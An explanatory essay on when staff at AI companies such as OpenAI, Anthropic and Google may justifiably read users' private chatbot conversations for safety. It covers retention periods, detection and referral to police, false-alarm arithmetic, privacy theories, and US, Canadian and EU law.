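# When human review of private AI conversations is justified for safety oversight

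## How does a private conversation with an AI come to be read by a person?

In human review of AI conversations, a company that runs a chatbot has an employee or contractor read all or part of what a user wrote to it. OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) all do this. Much of the reading is for safety. Software scans conversations for signs that someone may be about to hurt themselves or others, and staff read some of the ones it flags. The company may then close the account, alert a relative or call the police.

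Many users would not expect a person to read their conversations with an AI, because a chat with a machine feels private. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, treat such a chat as private in the sense that the user neither addresses it to a particular person nor posts it for others to read. They also point out that it is stored on company servers, where software and reviewers can access it, and that a conversation about a risk to somebody's life is no longer the user's concern alone.

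### Where the conversation is, and for how long

A chatbot message goes to the provider's servers, where the model generates a reply, and the provider keeps a copy of both. Anthropic encrypts its copy, which protects it from outsiders, but the company can still open a conversation when its own rules allow.

How long the copy lasts depends on the provider, the user's settings, and whether the conversation has drawn attention, often because an automated system flagged it as possibly dangerous or against the rules. The periods below come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, and apply to personal accounts unless the table notes otherwise.

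| Provider | Ordinary chat | Temporary chat | Chat that drew attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Longer if security or legal duties require it; no fixed period |
| Anthropic | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Up to 30 days unless flagged (business accounts) | If flagged: text up to 2 years, risk scores up to 7 years |
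| Google | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | 72 hours | If a person reviewed it: up to 3 years |

The long periods in the last column start from different events. Anthropic's two years apply once software has flagged a chat, whether or not anyone opens it. Google's three years apply to chats that a reviewer has seen, and deleting the chat does not shorten the period. Anthropic can also keep a chat's risk scores for five years longer than its text, and once the text is gone, nobody can check the scores against the words that produced them.

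If a user lets Anthropic train its models on their chats, the company can also keep those chats longer, for up to five years, without identifying details.

### Four routes to a reader

Conversations reach a human reader mainly in four ways. Software may flag a conversation as a safety concern. The company may pick it for a routine quality check, in which a reviewer grades the chatbot's reply. The user may send it in with a complaint or comment. A government or a litigant may demand it.

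People who send feedback can share more than the reply they are complaining about. When a Gemini user who has turned off activity saving submits feedback, Google also collects that user's chats from the last 24 hours, including any uploaded files. Trained teams review the material, and Google keeps it for up to three years. OpenAI also accepts reports from people who come across a chat someone else shared.

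OpenAI receives few legal demands relative to the size of its service. Its *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for content, 620 for non-content data, and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026.

Cheon and colleagues observe that when a company receives a legal demand, it is responding to a suspicion that already exists. With feedback, the user starts the process. With safety flags and quality checks, the provider selects the conversation by its own criteria, often without the user's knowledge. These last two routes most need justification, so the rest of the discussion covers only them.

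### From flag to referral at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which the company published in April, sets out the safety route from beginning to end. It starts with detection, which involves no human reader. OpenAI runs several kinds of tool over what users write and do:

- Classifiers are models that have learned from labelled examples to give a text a score, for instance for how likely it is to contain a threat.
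- Reasoning models are language models that work through a text at some length before they return a verdict, so they can take in more of the setting.
- Hash matching compares a digital fingerprint of a file with the fingerprints of known illegal files. It finds copies, and is of no use against a plan that someone has just written down.
- Blocklists are lists of forbidden items, such as particular terms or web addresses.

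OpenAI does not explain how it combines the results. It stresses that a message can look harmless alone but worrying as part of a pattern, within one long conversation or across several. To help ChatGPT itself respond more carefully in such cases, OpenAI has a model write short safety summaries, which the company keeps for a limited time and uses only when they are relevant to a serious concern.

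Trained staff then review the flagged conversation in context, which for OpenAI means the exchange itself, the conversation around it and any relevant behaviour over time. OpenAI says it does this because software can detect a worrying signal but miss the intent behind it. For example, a novelist and a would-be attacker may type the same sentence. But reading in context also means that one flagged message can expose much more than that message to a stranger. OpenAI limits reviewers' access, confines it to secure systems and requires reviewers to keep what they read confidential.

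OpenAI's pages differ on whether a person reads every flagged conversation. In the April account, staff assess an account or conversation when the systems flag it, with no exception mentioned. *Transparency & content moderation*, which OpenAI updated a few days later, says the team "may review" flagged content. The looser wording is probably closer to practice, since the April account also allows for giving low-risk cases a lower priority. This is a form of triage, which means sorting flagged conversations by apparent risk to decide which ones a person reads and how soon.

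A reviewer can dismiss the case, find a breach of the rules, or escalate it for closer review. A serious breach usually leads to a ban. OpenAI then aims to cut off access immediately, close the person's other accounts and stop them from opening new ones. Milder measures include warnings and limits on sharing. Most bans, including those for violence, are known only to the company and the user. In June 2025, OpenAI suspended one account over conversations about gun violence without telling the police. The following February, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

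If a case shows signs of serious real-world harm, staff investigate it further and rate the overall risk against structured criteria. OpenAI does this for only a small share of cases and consults mental health and behavioural experts on the difficult ones. If the investigators find an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", the company makes a referral, which means it gives a conversation or account details to the police or another state authority without being asked. The user need not have named a target, a weapon or a date. OpenAI keeps its criteria flexible because people planning violence may not describe their plans explicitly to a chatbot.

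In some cases, a relative gets an alert instead. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may get a contact alert, a message that the teenager may be at risk, when software and trained reviewers detect signs of acute distress. The alert does not include the conversation. In April OpenAI was preparing a similar alert for adults, who would choose the recipient.

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports the only figure the company has released for referrals over possible violence. Rijo notes that OpenAI did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many led to charges, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. The company has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to particular measures. Reports of child sexual abuse material are separate and far more numerous. In the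 first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 of them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such material. US law requires providers to report this material once they know of it, even if further harm is unlikely.

As a last step, a user can appeal a ban or another penalty, and OpenAI reverses it if the appeal succeeds. This protects people whom the company has penalised, but someone whose conversation a reviewer read and dismissed has no penalty to contest and may never find out that it was read.

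### What Anthropic and Google disclose

Anthropic and Google confirm the main elements of the same route but describe them more briefly. By default, Anthropic employees cannot open conversations. One exception is review to enforce the company's usage policy, which only designated members of its Trust & Safety team may carry out, on a need-to-know basis. This description identifies the readers more clearly than OpenAI's "trained personnel" but omits what they decide and by what test. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) draws on press coverage to recount a Florida arrest report that fills in some of the missing sequence. According to the report, Anthropic's software flagged a woman's messages about shooting up a sheriff's office, a team read them because they were so severe, and the company reported her.

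Google says that people review chats to keep Gemini safe and to deal with breaches of its terms. Users can keep conversations away from reviewers who work on improving the product by turning off the Keep Activity setting or using a temporary chat, but Google says it may still use human reviewers to protect itself, its users and the public. In explaining its legal grounds under European and British law, Google lists "reviewing suspicious activity and interactions flagged as problematic" among its legitimate interests.

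Cheon and colleagues had three evaluators review 27 public documents from six major American AI companies and found that none of the companies had published the specific facts that decide whether they refer a case to the police. The companies may well have detailed internal rules, which the study did not cover, but users cannot look them up.

### Thresholds and false alarms

Any system of this kind has a threshold, the risk score or set of facts at which a conversation moves to the next stage. A small example with invented numbers shows why the choice of threshold matters so much.

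Suppose software screens 100,000 conversations, of which 10 are dangerous. The base rate, the share of all conversations that are dangerous, is one in 10,000. If the software flags 8 of those 10, its recall, the share of dangerous conversations that it flags, is 80 percent. If it also flags one in every hundred of the 99,990 harmless conversations, it produces about 1,000 false positives, which are harmless conversations flagged as dangerous. Only 8 of the roughly 1,008 flagged conversations are then dangerous, so the software's precision, the share of flagged conversations that are dangerous, is about 0.8 percent. Staff who read every flagged conversation would open about 125 harmless ones for each dangerous one.

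The company could raise the threshold for flagging. If the software then flagged only 100 harmless conversations and 5 dangerous ones, precision would rise to nearly 5 percent, but the software would miss half of the dangerous conversations. Triage makes the flagged conversations easier to work through, although a quiet but serious threat can end up near the bottom of the queue.

OpenAI has not published enough figures to replace the invented numbers with real ones. It reported about 200 referrals in a quarter, and *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) mentions more than 900 million users, which works out to about one referral for every few million users. Judging the system would also require knowing how many conversations staff read to arrive at those referrals and how many dangerous users they missed.

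### Looking for dangerous users, looking for faults in the AI

People also read conversations for routine quality checks, which assess the AI's replies rather than whether the user is about to hurt someone. Cox describes hundreds of contractors who rate ChatGPT's replies to real users, looking for faults such as flattery.

Safety review has to keep some link between a conversation and the account, because a company cannot ban or refer a person it cannot identify. Quality review does not need that link. The contractors in Cox's report do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to strip out personal information before review, though it concedes that some gets through. Anthropic separates chats from the user's ID before anyone reviews them for model improvement, according to its *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, and Google disconnects chats from the account before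 it sends them to outside contractors.

Users of Claude and Gemini can use a setting to keep their chats out of product improvement, but those chats can still be reviewed for safety. In practice the two purposes overlap. Anthropic may use flagged conversations to improve its internal safety models and for safety research, so a chat that software flagged because of the user can later be used for work on the AI. A harmful reply can also be evidence about both the user and the model, since it may show that the user sought help with violence and that the model gave it.

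Human review may expose a user to the company, and then perhaps to the police, for merely confiding a dangerous thought. Without it, an attack that a user described in advance may go ahead.

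## What conditions would justify letting a person read?

Whether a person should be allowed to read a chat depends partly on when the user loses privacy. If that happens as soon as software scans the chat, a reviewer who opens it later adds little harm. If it happens only when a person reads the words, the company needs a good reason each time it opens a chat. Philosophers argued about this long before chatbots, mostly over wiretaps, email and lost diaries.

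### Does a scan already cost the user privacy?

In *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis*, the US appeals judge Posner (2005) defended the mass collection of data for counterterrorism. Posner argued that machines cannot invade privacy by collecting and sorting data, because "a computer is not a sentient being", and that the sorting keeps people from seeing most of the data. The law professor Daniel Solove objected on the TeachPrivacy blog that, by this reasoning, the government could put cameras in every home as long as only computers watched. Solove also found the argument hard to reconcile with one of Posner's own rulings, that disclosing a medical record can invade a patient's privacy even if nobody could work out who the patient is. The two positions are consistent if what invades privacy is a person reading the record, whether or not the reader knows whose it is.

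Macnish (2018), in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, defends a more careful version of this view, the access account, which holds that people lose privacy only when someone actually accesses their information. Macnish imagines leaving a diary in a café and returning half an hour later to find it on a stranger's table. If the stranger never opened it, the owner lost control of the diary but did not lose any privacy.

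Macnish accepts that losing control can be harmful even when privacy is intact. In another version of the story, the stranger never opens the diary but pretends to have read it and demands money. The owner is worse off than if the stranger had read the diary and kept quiet. Whoever holds the diary also decides whether to open it, and may gain from doing so while the owner is harmed. A provider that stores chats is in a similar position, although the public may also benefit.

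The main rival to the access account is the control account, on which people lose privacy when they lose control over who can access their information. *Too Much Info* (Mainz and Uhrenfeldt, 2020) presents both as theories of when someone violates the right to privacy. Control theorists hold that a person's involuntary loss of control over unwanted access to personal information is enough for a violation. Access theorists hold that someone must also actually access the information.

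Suppose a user tells a chatbot about an affair. Software gives the conversation a low risk score, nobody opens it, and the user later deletes it. Posner and Macnish would find no loss of privacy. On the simplest control account, the user lost control of the conversation, and therefore privacy, on pressing send, because the company could open it from then on. That makes it hard to explain why anyone should mind a person reading the conversation more than a server storing it.

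Some control theorists have since refined the account to avoid this problem. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt distinguish a weaker kind of control, being able to stop someone who tries to look, from a stronger kind, in which nobody else is able to look at all. Users give up the stronger kind when they send a message. They lose the weaker kind only when someone tries to look and they cannot prevent it, which never happened with the unopened diary. Menges (2020), in *Did the NSA and GCHQ Diminish Our Privacy?*, reaches a similar result by asking whether the person is the right kind of source of any flow of information that takes place. On this view, the user's privacy is undiminished if nobody opens the chat, but if a reviewer opens it because of a company rule, the user is not the source of that flow.

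So theorists on both sides can agree that an unopened chat is still private, provided that a scan does not count as someone looking. Müller (2009), in *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?*, argues that a machine breaches privacy if it understands what it analyses, and that if it does not, a person has to complete the analysis and breaches privacy by doing so. The second claim seems wrong for most chats, since a low score ends the process without a person reading anything. The first applies only if the software understands what it scans.

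Elliott and Soifer (2022), in *AI Technologies, Privacy, and Security*, think an AI system that gathers data does not invade privacy in the strict sense, which protects our interest in how other people perceive us. We show different sides of ourselves to different people, and we learn who we are partly from how they react. They compare the system to the neighbour's cat rather than the neighbour, because it may observe a great deal but attaches no meaning to what it observes.

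The comparison to a cat was easier to accept in early 2022 than it is now, when a model can work through a long conversation and return a reasoned verdict on the writer's intentions. Still, the user does not have to face the model at work the next day, and the interest that Elliott and Soifer describe is in other people's opinions. They distinguish it from security interests, meaning protection from harm that someone does with the information. Software can damage those without any person reading the conversation, for instance by closing an account or, in an example they take from Macnish, by starting legal action by itself.

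It seems reasonable to treat scanning as a risk that needs safeguards and human reading as the step at which a user clearly loses privacy.

### What changes as a chat moves through the company

Contextual integrity, a theory developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, holds that a flow of information respects privacy when it follows the norms of the setting it came from. Five elements describe any flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information is shared, such as confidentiality or consent. Changing any of these elements creates a new flow that needs its own justification. For example, a doctor who tells a patient's employer about the patient's drinking violates the norms of medical care because the employer is the wrong recipient, even though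 the information is the same.

Cheon and colleagues apply the theory to referral by following a chat through five stages.

| Stage | Sender and recipient | Type of information | Transmission principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | User to AI model | Thoughts, feelings, questions | To generate a reply |
| Detection | Company to its detection software | The conversation | To find risks or breaches of the rules |
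| Review | Company to its reviewers | The flagged conversation | To decide whether to refer |
| Referral | Company to police | All or part of the conversation, and account details | The company's criteria, within the law |
| Later use | Police to prosecutors and courts | The records that the police received | Criminal proceedings |

At detection, the purpose changes from answering the user to looking for danger. At review, a person becomes the recipient. Referral changes the recipient again and may add account details to the text, and in later use the purpose shifts from preventing harm to punishing someone. Only the subject of the information stays much the same. This is usually the user, but also includes anyone the user writes about. Cheon and colleagues compare every stage with the original conversation, not just with the stage before, so that a series of small changes still counts as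 a large one.

This approach requires a starting norm, but people have not yet settled the norms of talking to an AI. Cheon and colleagues therefore choose the norm that the company should use a conversation only to respond to the user and must justify any other use. They acknowledge that this is a moral choice, not a finding about what users expect. They put the burden on the company because it changes the flow of information and because it knows the detection standards and the user does not.

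One could also reasonably start from the idea that any online service polices abuse. Cheon and colleagues partly share this view. They accept detection and review to prevent abuse if the company discloses the scope and standards of both, but they keep their strict conditions for sharing information with the state.

### Eight criteria for going to the police

Those strict conditions are eight criteria, each of which is required, presumptive, or recommended. A referral must meet every required criterion to be justified. It may miss a presumptive criterion only under a narrow exception that the company has published in advance. Recommended criteria give the user more protection, but a referral can be justified without them.

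| Criterion | What it asks | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Is there a risk of serious harm to life or physical safety? | Required |
| Imminence | Is the harm about to happen? | Presumptive |
| Identifiable target | Is it apparent which person, place or group is at risk? | Presumptive |
| Basis of judgment | Does the decision rest on facts in the conversation, does a person review it first, and has the company published the deciding factors? | Required |
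| Recipient | Does the information go to someone suited to the risk, with only risks to others going to the police? | Recommended |
| Minimal information | Does the company disclose what types of information it passes on, and pass on only what is necessary? | Required |
| Control of later use | Does the state separately control the use of the conversation to punish the user for it? | Recommended (for the state) |
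| Notice | Does the company publish its criteria and procedures in advance, and tell the user about the referral once the risk is over? | Required in advance, recommended afterwards |

Cheon and colleagues decide how strong each condition should be by comparing three sets of US rules that let someone break confidentiality to prevent harm: the federal rules on health privacy, the federal statute on stored communications, and California's rules for psychotherapists. All three require serious harm and a judgment based on facts or good faith, so the paper treats these conditions as required. Only California's rules require an identifiable victim, so the paper treats that condition as presumptive.

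All three rules require imminence in some form, but Cheon and colleagues make it only a presumptive requirement, because a strict one would prevent a company from referring someone who describes buying a weapon for an attack but has not set a date. Their exception applies when the means and preparations are concrete and a human reviewer has confirmed both an intent to attack and a realistic possibility of carrying it out. Cheon and colleagues also require human review and published deciding factors, though none of the three rules requires either. Their reasons are that automated judgments can err, somebody should be responsible for the decision, and an arrest is hard to undo. These are good moral arguments, but they do not come from existing law.

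The legal rules matter only if an AI chat resembles the situations they were written for. Cheon and colleagues compare it with confidential counselling, online posts and private messages, each of which it only partly resembles.

Counselling is similar because people confide dangerous thoughts in both settings, but a chatbot company lacks a therapist's professional duty of secrecy. To address this, Cheon and colleagues would also require the company to publish the factors it uses to decide and to involve a person in the process. They do not dwell on how much less a reviewer knows about the user. A therapist who warns the police has heard the patient in person, can ask what the patient meant, and may have known the patient for years, while a reviewer has only a stranger's transcript. Rules that trust a therapist's judgment may therefore be too permissive for a company.

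Companies store and monitor both online posts and AI chats, but people write posts for others to see, so someone who publishes a threat has little reason to object when a moderator reads it. Cheon and colleagues take their safeguards from counselling and private messages rather than from posts, which seems right.

Companies also store private messages and normally keep them confidential, but those messages go to another person. Someone who receives a threatening email may be frightened by it, but can call the police. A threat typed to a chatbot frightens nobody because nobody receives it, but this also means the provider may be the only one able to notice it.

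All these analogies help more with referral than with reading. The exceptions for therapists cover what they may do with something a patient has already told them, not when an outsider may open the patient's file to look for threats.

### What carries over to reading

Reading affects many more users than referral does. If users clearly lose privacy when a person reads their conversations, disclosing the scope and standards of review does not seem enough to justify reading them. Adapting some of the eight criteria to the earlier decision to let a person read gives four conditions.

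**The possible harm must be serious.** The severity standard for referral applies almost unchanged to human review. A reviewer should open a private chat only over a possible threat to someone's life or physical safety. For lesser breaches, such as spam, software can warn the user or limit the account, and users who think it made a mistake can appeal to a human reviewer. A company that wants to read chats over other harms, such as large frauds, would need a separate argument, since Cheon and colleagues do not accept a risk to property alone as grounds for referral.

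Imminence and an identifiable target do not carry over in the same way, because a reviewer often opens a chat to find out whether there is a target or a date. The company therefore cannot require both to be known before review. These criteria are more useful in triage.

Müller argues that being tagged as a suspect by a machine is not sufficient legal grounds for breaching a person's privacy. This is a problem for safety review, where a flag is often all the company has. One way to address it is to require the company, before anyone opens the chat, to say what it needs to find out, why its software cannot find that out, and what it would do differently depending on the answer. Asking whether a threat is part of a story might qualify, but asking whether the chat contains anything worrying would not.

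As models improve, fewer questions should pass this test, and reviewers should read less. They should still read some conversations as long as companies make referrals to the police. Even if software became very accurate, there would still be a case for having a person read the conversation before a referral, so that somebody can answer for the decision.

The requirement to pass on minimal information also applies inside the company. A reviewer can begin with the flagged message and a few messages on either side, and open more only if those don't answer the question that prompted the review. But a sentence out of context is easy to misread, and a reviewer who sees too little may escalate a harmless chat. The best compromise is probably to widen the excerpt in steps and record a reason for each.

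The reviewer can also start without the user's name, which reduces the loss of privacy but does not remove it. Elliott and Soifer give the example of a woman who has to cross a public place with only a small towel. She may protect her privacy best by wrapping it around her head, so that people see her body but don't know it is hers. But a stranger's reading can still be an intrusion even when the stranger doesn't know whose records they are, as Posner's ruling on medical records illustrates. Chats are also full of clues about who wrote them.

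**Few people should read each chat.** If a user loses privacy when someone reads, each extra reader adds to the loss. One trained reviewer should be enough to dismiss a case. A second is easier to justify when the company is considering a referral, because a mistake could lead to an arrest. If Elliott and Soifer are right that privacy protects how other people see us, the worst reader is someone the user knows, and reviewers should pass any chat whose author they recognise to another reviewer.

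The criteria on later use and notice also have counterparts inside the company. The company should not use what a reviewer learns while checking for a threat in unrelated work, and users should be able to learn in advance what kinds of concern lead a person to read their conversations.

### Objections from both sides

Some people will argue that these conditions are unnecessary because users accepted the terms of service, and this argument has some merit. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt treat the right to privacy as one that people can waive, and they discuss a couple who shout at each other with the windows open. Under one prominent version of the control account of privacy, the couple have waived their right, and passers-by who hear them do nothing wrong.

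But the couple know that the windows are open, whereas a chatbot user may know that review exists without knowing what triggers it. Tran and others (2025), cited by Cheon and colleagues, found that users' acceptance of disclosure to third parties depends on conditions such as informed consent and the removal of identifying details. Menges (2024) argues in *The right to privacy and the deep self* that others may make our personal information flow only if the flow expresses our deep self and does not conflict with it, which would require more than clicking to accept the terms. This may be too demanding for a practical rule. Accepting the terms does give the company permission to run a review system, but it does not give the company a reason to open a particular chat, and it cannot waive the rights of other people the user writes about.

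A more serious worry is that strict conditions will miss attacks. The obvious example is Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI said it did not refer the account because it had found no credible and imminent plan. But as Cheon and colleagues point out, the account had already been through detection and human review. The decision depended on the threshold for referral, and stricter rules on reading would not obviously have changed it. The conditions above also don't require an imminent attack or a known target, the two requirements most likely to exclude an attacker who is vague about the details.

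These conditions would still miss some people. A user whose messages each look harmless may never give the company a specific question to ask, and a reviewer who sees only an excerpt may overlook the message that mattered. Reading more would catch some of these cases, but it would also expose the conversations of many more people who are no danger to anyone. Whether that is justified depends on how often reading prevents an attack.

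One objection is that no company should read private thoughts at all. Modern criminal law does not punish thought alone, and many people use a chatbot much as they would a diary. Cheon and colleagues take this objection seriously and make protection the rule, but they reply that a chat, unlike a thought, is stored and may affect someone else's life. One could also argue that a chatbot, unlike a diary, answers its user. If that user is planning an attack, the company's product may be helping, which gives the company a responsibility that a notebook maker does not have.

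A ban on reading could also make users less safe. If the company kept its scanning software but removed the reviewers, users would keep their privacy in Macnish's sense, but the software would have to close accounts or alert the police without anyone checking for false alarms. An opponent of reading can avoid this by rejecting scanning and referral as well. That position is consistent, but it means accepting that the company will do nothing about an attack a user has described to its product unless somebody else reports it.

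### A novelist's chat

A user might spend three weeks with a chatbot planning a crime novel in which a bookkeeper shoots the business partner who cheated her. The messages contain plenty of violence, but they also discuss chapters, viewpoints and a detective. A model can recognise this as fiction, so there is no question for a person to answer, and nobody should read the chat.

In the fourth week, the user renames the partner after the owner of a real firm in the user's town and moves the murder to that firm's street. The possible harm, a real murder, is extremely serious. Software can establish that the name and address are real, but it may not be able to tell why the user chose them. Novelists borrow names from real people, sometimes out of spite, and usually change them before publication. Whether the story has become a plan is a specific enough question to justify letting a person read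 the conversation. The firm's owner, who never agreed to any terms of service, also has an interest in the answer.

One reviewer, who isn't shown the account name, then reads the messages where the names changed and a few before and after them. If they contain dialogue and a reminder to invent a new name before the book goes to the publisher, the reviewer should close the case without reading the other three weeks of messages.

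Suppose instead that the user drops the story, asks what time the owner usually leaves work, and mentions having bought a gun for the job. The reviewer now has good reason to read further and to bring in a colleague. If the wider conversation confirms that the user intends to attack and could realistically do so, the case meets the conditions for referral. The harm is serious, the target is known, and the user has made a concrete preparation. No date is known, but the exception that Cheon and colleagues propose covers that gap.

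The excerpt could also fall between these two. The names are real and the anger is clearly the user's own, but there is no weapon, plan or sign of preparation. Cheon and colleagues consider a similar case, in which someone vents rage and writes about wanting to kill people, and conclude that the company should not go to the police. It can point the user towards counselling if that seems useful. The software can keep scanning, but a reviewer would need a new reason to reopen the chat, such as a question about the owner's movements.

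## What does the law permit, require and forbid?

The law only partly matches the moral conditions in the last section. In the United States, a chatbot company may read almost anything on its own servers. The law is stricter about what the company may give the police, but it mostly lets the company decide whether to give them anything. European law requires a legal basis before anyone reads a chat. Canada has no special rules for chatbots yet, though its Parliament is considering some.

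| | Allowed | Required | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Reading flagged chats; telling the police about a life-threatening emergency | Reporting apparent child sexual abuse material once the company knows of it; crisis protocols for companion chatbots in some states | Giving the police the contents of chats outside listed exceptions, if the main federal statute covers chatbots |
| Canada | Telling someone who needs to know about a life-threatening emergency | Informing the user of such a disclosure; Bill C-34 would add crisis measures and public reporting | Most other disclosures without consent |
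| European Union | Reading with a legal basis; reporting individual threats | Reporting suspected crimes that threaten life, if a chatbot counts as a hosting service | Using sensitive data without a specific exception; most serious decisions made by software alone |

### Reading and reporting in the United States

The main federal statute is the Stored Communications Act of 1986 (SCA), which protects emails and other messages that a company holds for its users. It forbids the company to disclose the contents of those messages unless an exception applies. It does not stop the company's own staff from reading them, because its ban on unauthorised access exempts anything the company authorises.

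Referrals over possible violence rely on the emergency exception, section 2702(b)(8). A provider may give the contents of messages to a government body if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The belief can be mistaken, and the danger can be to anyone, including the user. The exception covers only communications relating to the emergency, not the rest of the user's history.

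As Cheon and colleagues note, the exception permits disclosure but does not require it. A company that reads a credible plan for a murder and tells nobody has not broken the SCA. If a company does make a referral, the Act does not require it to tell the user later.

Two other exceptions fit safety review poorly. One covers disclosures that protect the provider's own rights or property. The other lets a provider give the police material that it obtained inadvertently and that appears to concern a crime, but a company that runs software to look for threats would struggle to argue that it found the material inadvertently. The Act's definition of a government body includes only US federal, state and local ones, so the emergency exception does not obviously cover a direct call to the police in British Columbia about a user in Tumbler Ridge. A company could go through the FBI instead.

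It is also uncertain whether the SCA covers chatbots at all. Congress wrote it for services that carry messages between people and services that store or process data for customers. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) argues that it does. For over 20 years, courts have treated the traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communications, even though there is only a computer at the other end, and they have treated search queries as the contents of communications. Prompts and replies look much like these communications. Pfefferkorn also points to a federal warrant for ChatGPT records whose supporting affidavit cites the SCA, but concedes that the agent may have copied a template meant for email.

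Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* reports similar views from a panel of privacy lawyers, though they accepted that the Act's outdated definitions could lead a court to decide otherwise. Two provisions could support such a decision. The rule for storage and processing services protects contents only if the provider is not authorised to access them for purposes other than storage and processing, and many chatbot companies reserve the right to train on chats. The Act also allows disclosure with the consent of a message's intended recipient, and a chatbot company could argue that it is the recipient.

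If such arguments succeeded, neither the SCA's ban on disclosure nor its emergency exception would apply, and the main limits on what a company could volunteer to the police would be its own promises and a patchwork of other laws. Even if the SCA does apply, it fits AI conversations awkwardly. Christakis (2026) observes in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* that companies are using an emergency framework built for email and messaging to judge unusually intimate material that is hard to interpret, and that they make almost nothing public about their criteria, volumes or error rates.

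Child sexual abuse material is the main case in which federal law requires companies to report what they find, rather than only permitting it. Section 2258A requires providers to report apparent material of this kind once they know of it, but not to monitor users or search for it. If a reviewer opens a chat because of a suspected threat and finds such an image, the company must then report it. The section's definition of a provider comes from the same body of law as the SCA, so the doubt about chatbots applies to this duty too, although the companies report anyway.

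Wiretap law imposes a different limit. JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation* (2026) counted 30 lawsuits in 2025 under federal and state wiretap statutes against businesses that deploy chatbots, up from two in 2021. Plaintiffs commonly accuse an outside vendor of listening in on a customer's conversation with a business. That claim is harder to make against OpenAI or Anthropic over a user's chat with the company's own product, because the company is arguably a party to the conversation.

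### Why it matters that a person has read the chat

The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches by the government, not by private companies. When a company searches its own servers and passes on what it finds, the police can rely on the private-search rule. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), Federal Express employees opened a damaged parcel, found white powder and called federal agents. The Supreme Court held that the agents needed no warrant to look again at what the employees had already seen. Examining more than the employees had seen could count as a new search.

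Later cases applied the rule to email. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software matched one attachment to a known illegal image, and AOL sent the unopened email, with its four attachments, to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, where an analyst opened the email and all the attachments. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the centre was a government body or the agent of one, and that it had searched more than AOL had, since AOL never opened the email.

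In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software identified four attachments as copies of images that its staff had previously classified as child sexual abuse material, and Google reported them. No one at Google had opened the user's files when an officer did so without a warrant. The Ninth Circuit held that this was a search and that the private-search rule did not excuse it, because the officer learned what the images showed, which Google's report had not described. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits have ruled the opposite way on similar facts, reasoning that a hash match is so reliable that opening the file reveals almost nothing new.

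That reasoning would be hard to extend to a chat because, unlike a hash match, a classifier that flags a threat assesses words that only the user has read. If a company forwarded a chat unread, police in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, would probably need a warrant to open it unless an emergency justified acting without one. If a reviewer has already read the chat, police can generally read the same messages without a warrant.

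Human review can therefore protect the user by stopping a false alarm from reaching the police, but if the alarm still reaches them, the review removes a reason for them to get a warrant. This gives reading in small excerpts a legal use as well as a moral one. If the reviewer opened 12 messages and the company sends the police 3 years of history, the private-search rule covers only those 12. A record of exactly what the reviewer read would help a court decide what the police could open without a warrant.

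All of this assumes that users have a constitutional privacy interest in their chats. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally have no such interest in records they have given to a business, such as their bank. The Supreme Court narrowed the doctrine in *Chatrie v. United States*. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) reports that the Court held, six to three, that the police carry out a search when they obtain a person's phone location data from a company. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to matter, but according to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search*, the majority replied that even two hours can reveal deeply private activities.

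A chat can reveal more than a map of someone's movements. One commentary, *Victory! Supreme Court Says Constitution Protects People’s Location Data*, stresses that the Court treated emails, documents and photographs held by companies as the user's own. Chats seem likely to get the same protection. But *Chatrie* is about information that the police demand, and it does not obviously change the law on a company that reads a conversation and then volunteers it.

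The private-search rule also does not apply if the company is acting for the government. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests that private railways carried out under federal rules. A law that ordered chatbot companies to scan every conversation for threats could similarly turn each scan into a government search without a warrant or any suspicion of the user, and courts could exclude the evidence. This is a major reason it matters that section 2258A requires companies to report what they find but does not require them to look. A scanning law could still help the police stop an attack, but it might make the attacker harder to convict.

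### Are chats confidential?

American courts have mostly said that a conversation with an AI about health or legal troubles does not have the protection it would have with a doctor or lawyer, although users often assume it has some. In *United States v. Heppner*, a fraud defendant had used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence and later shared them with his lawyers. Rakoff (2026) ruled that the roughly 31 documents were not privileged, because Claude is not a lawyer and the defendant had used it without any direction from counsel.

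Rakoff also held that the conversations were not confidential, because Anthropic stated in its privacy policy that it collected them, used them for training and might disclose them to the government. This complicates the moral argument that companies should publish their rules on review and referral, because the more openly a company warns users, the easier it becomes for a court to conclude that they had no right to expect confidentiality. Courts should be wary of that inference, since it leaves users with less protection when a company is open with them.

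The ruling in *Heppner* concerns privilege rather than the Fourth Amendment, so it does not establish that the police can collect chats from a company without a warrant. Agents had found the documents while searching the defendant's home under a warrant that nobody challenged. OpenAI's policy on government requests (OpenAI, 2026) still requires a warrant or its equivalent before the company gives US authorities the content of chats, except in emergencies.

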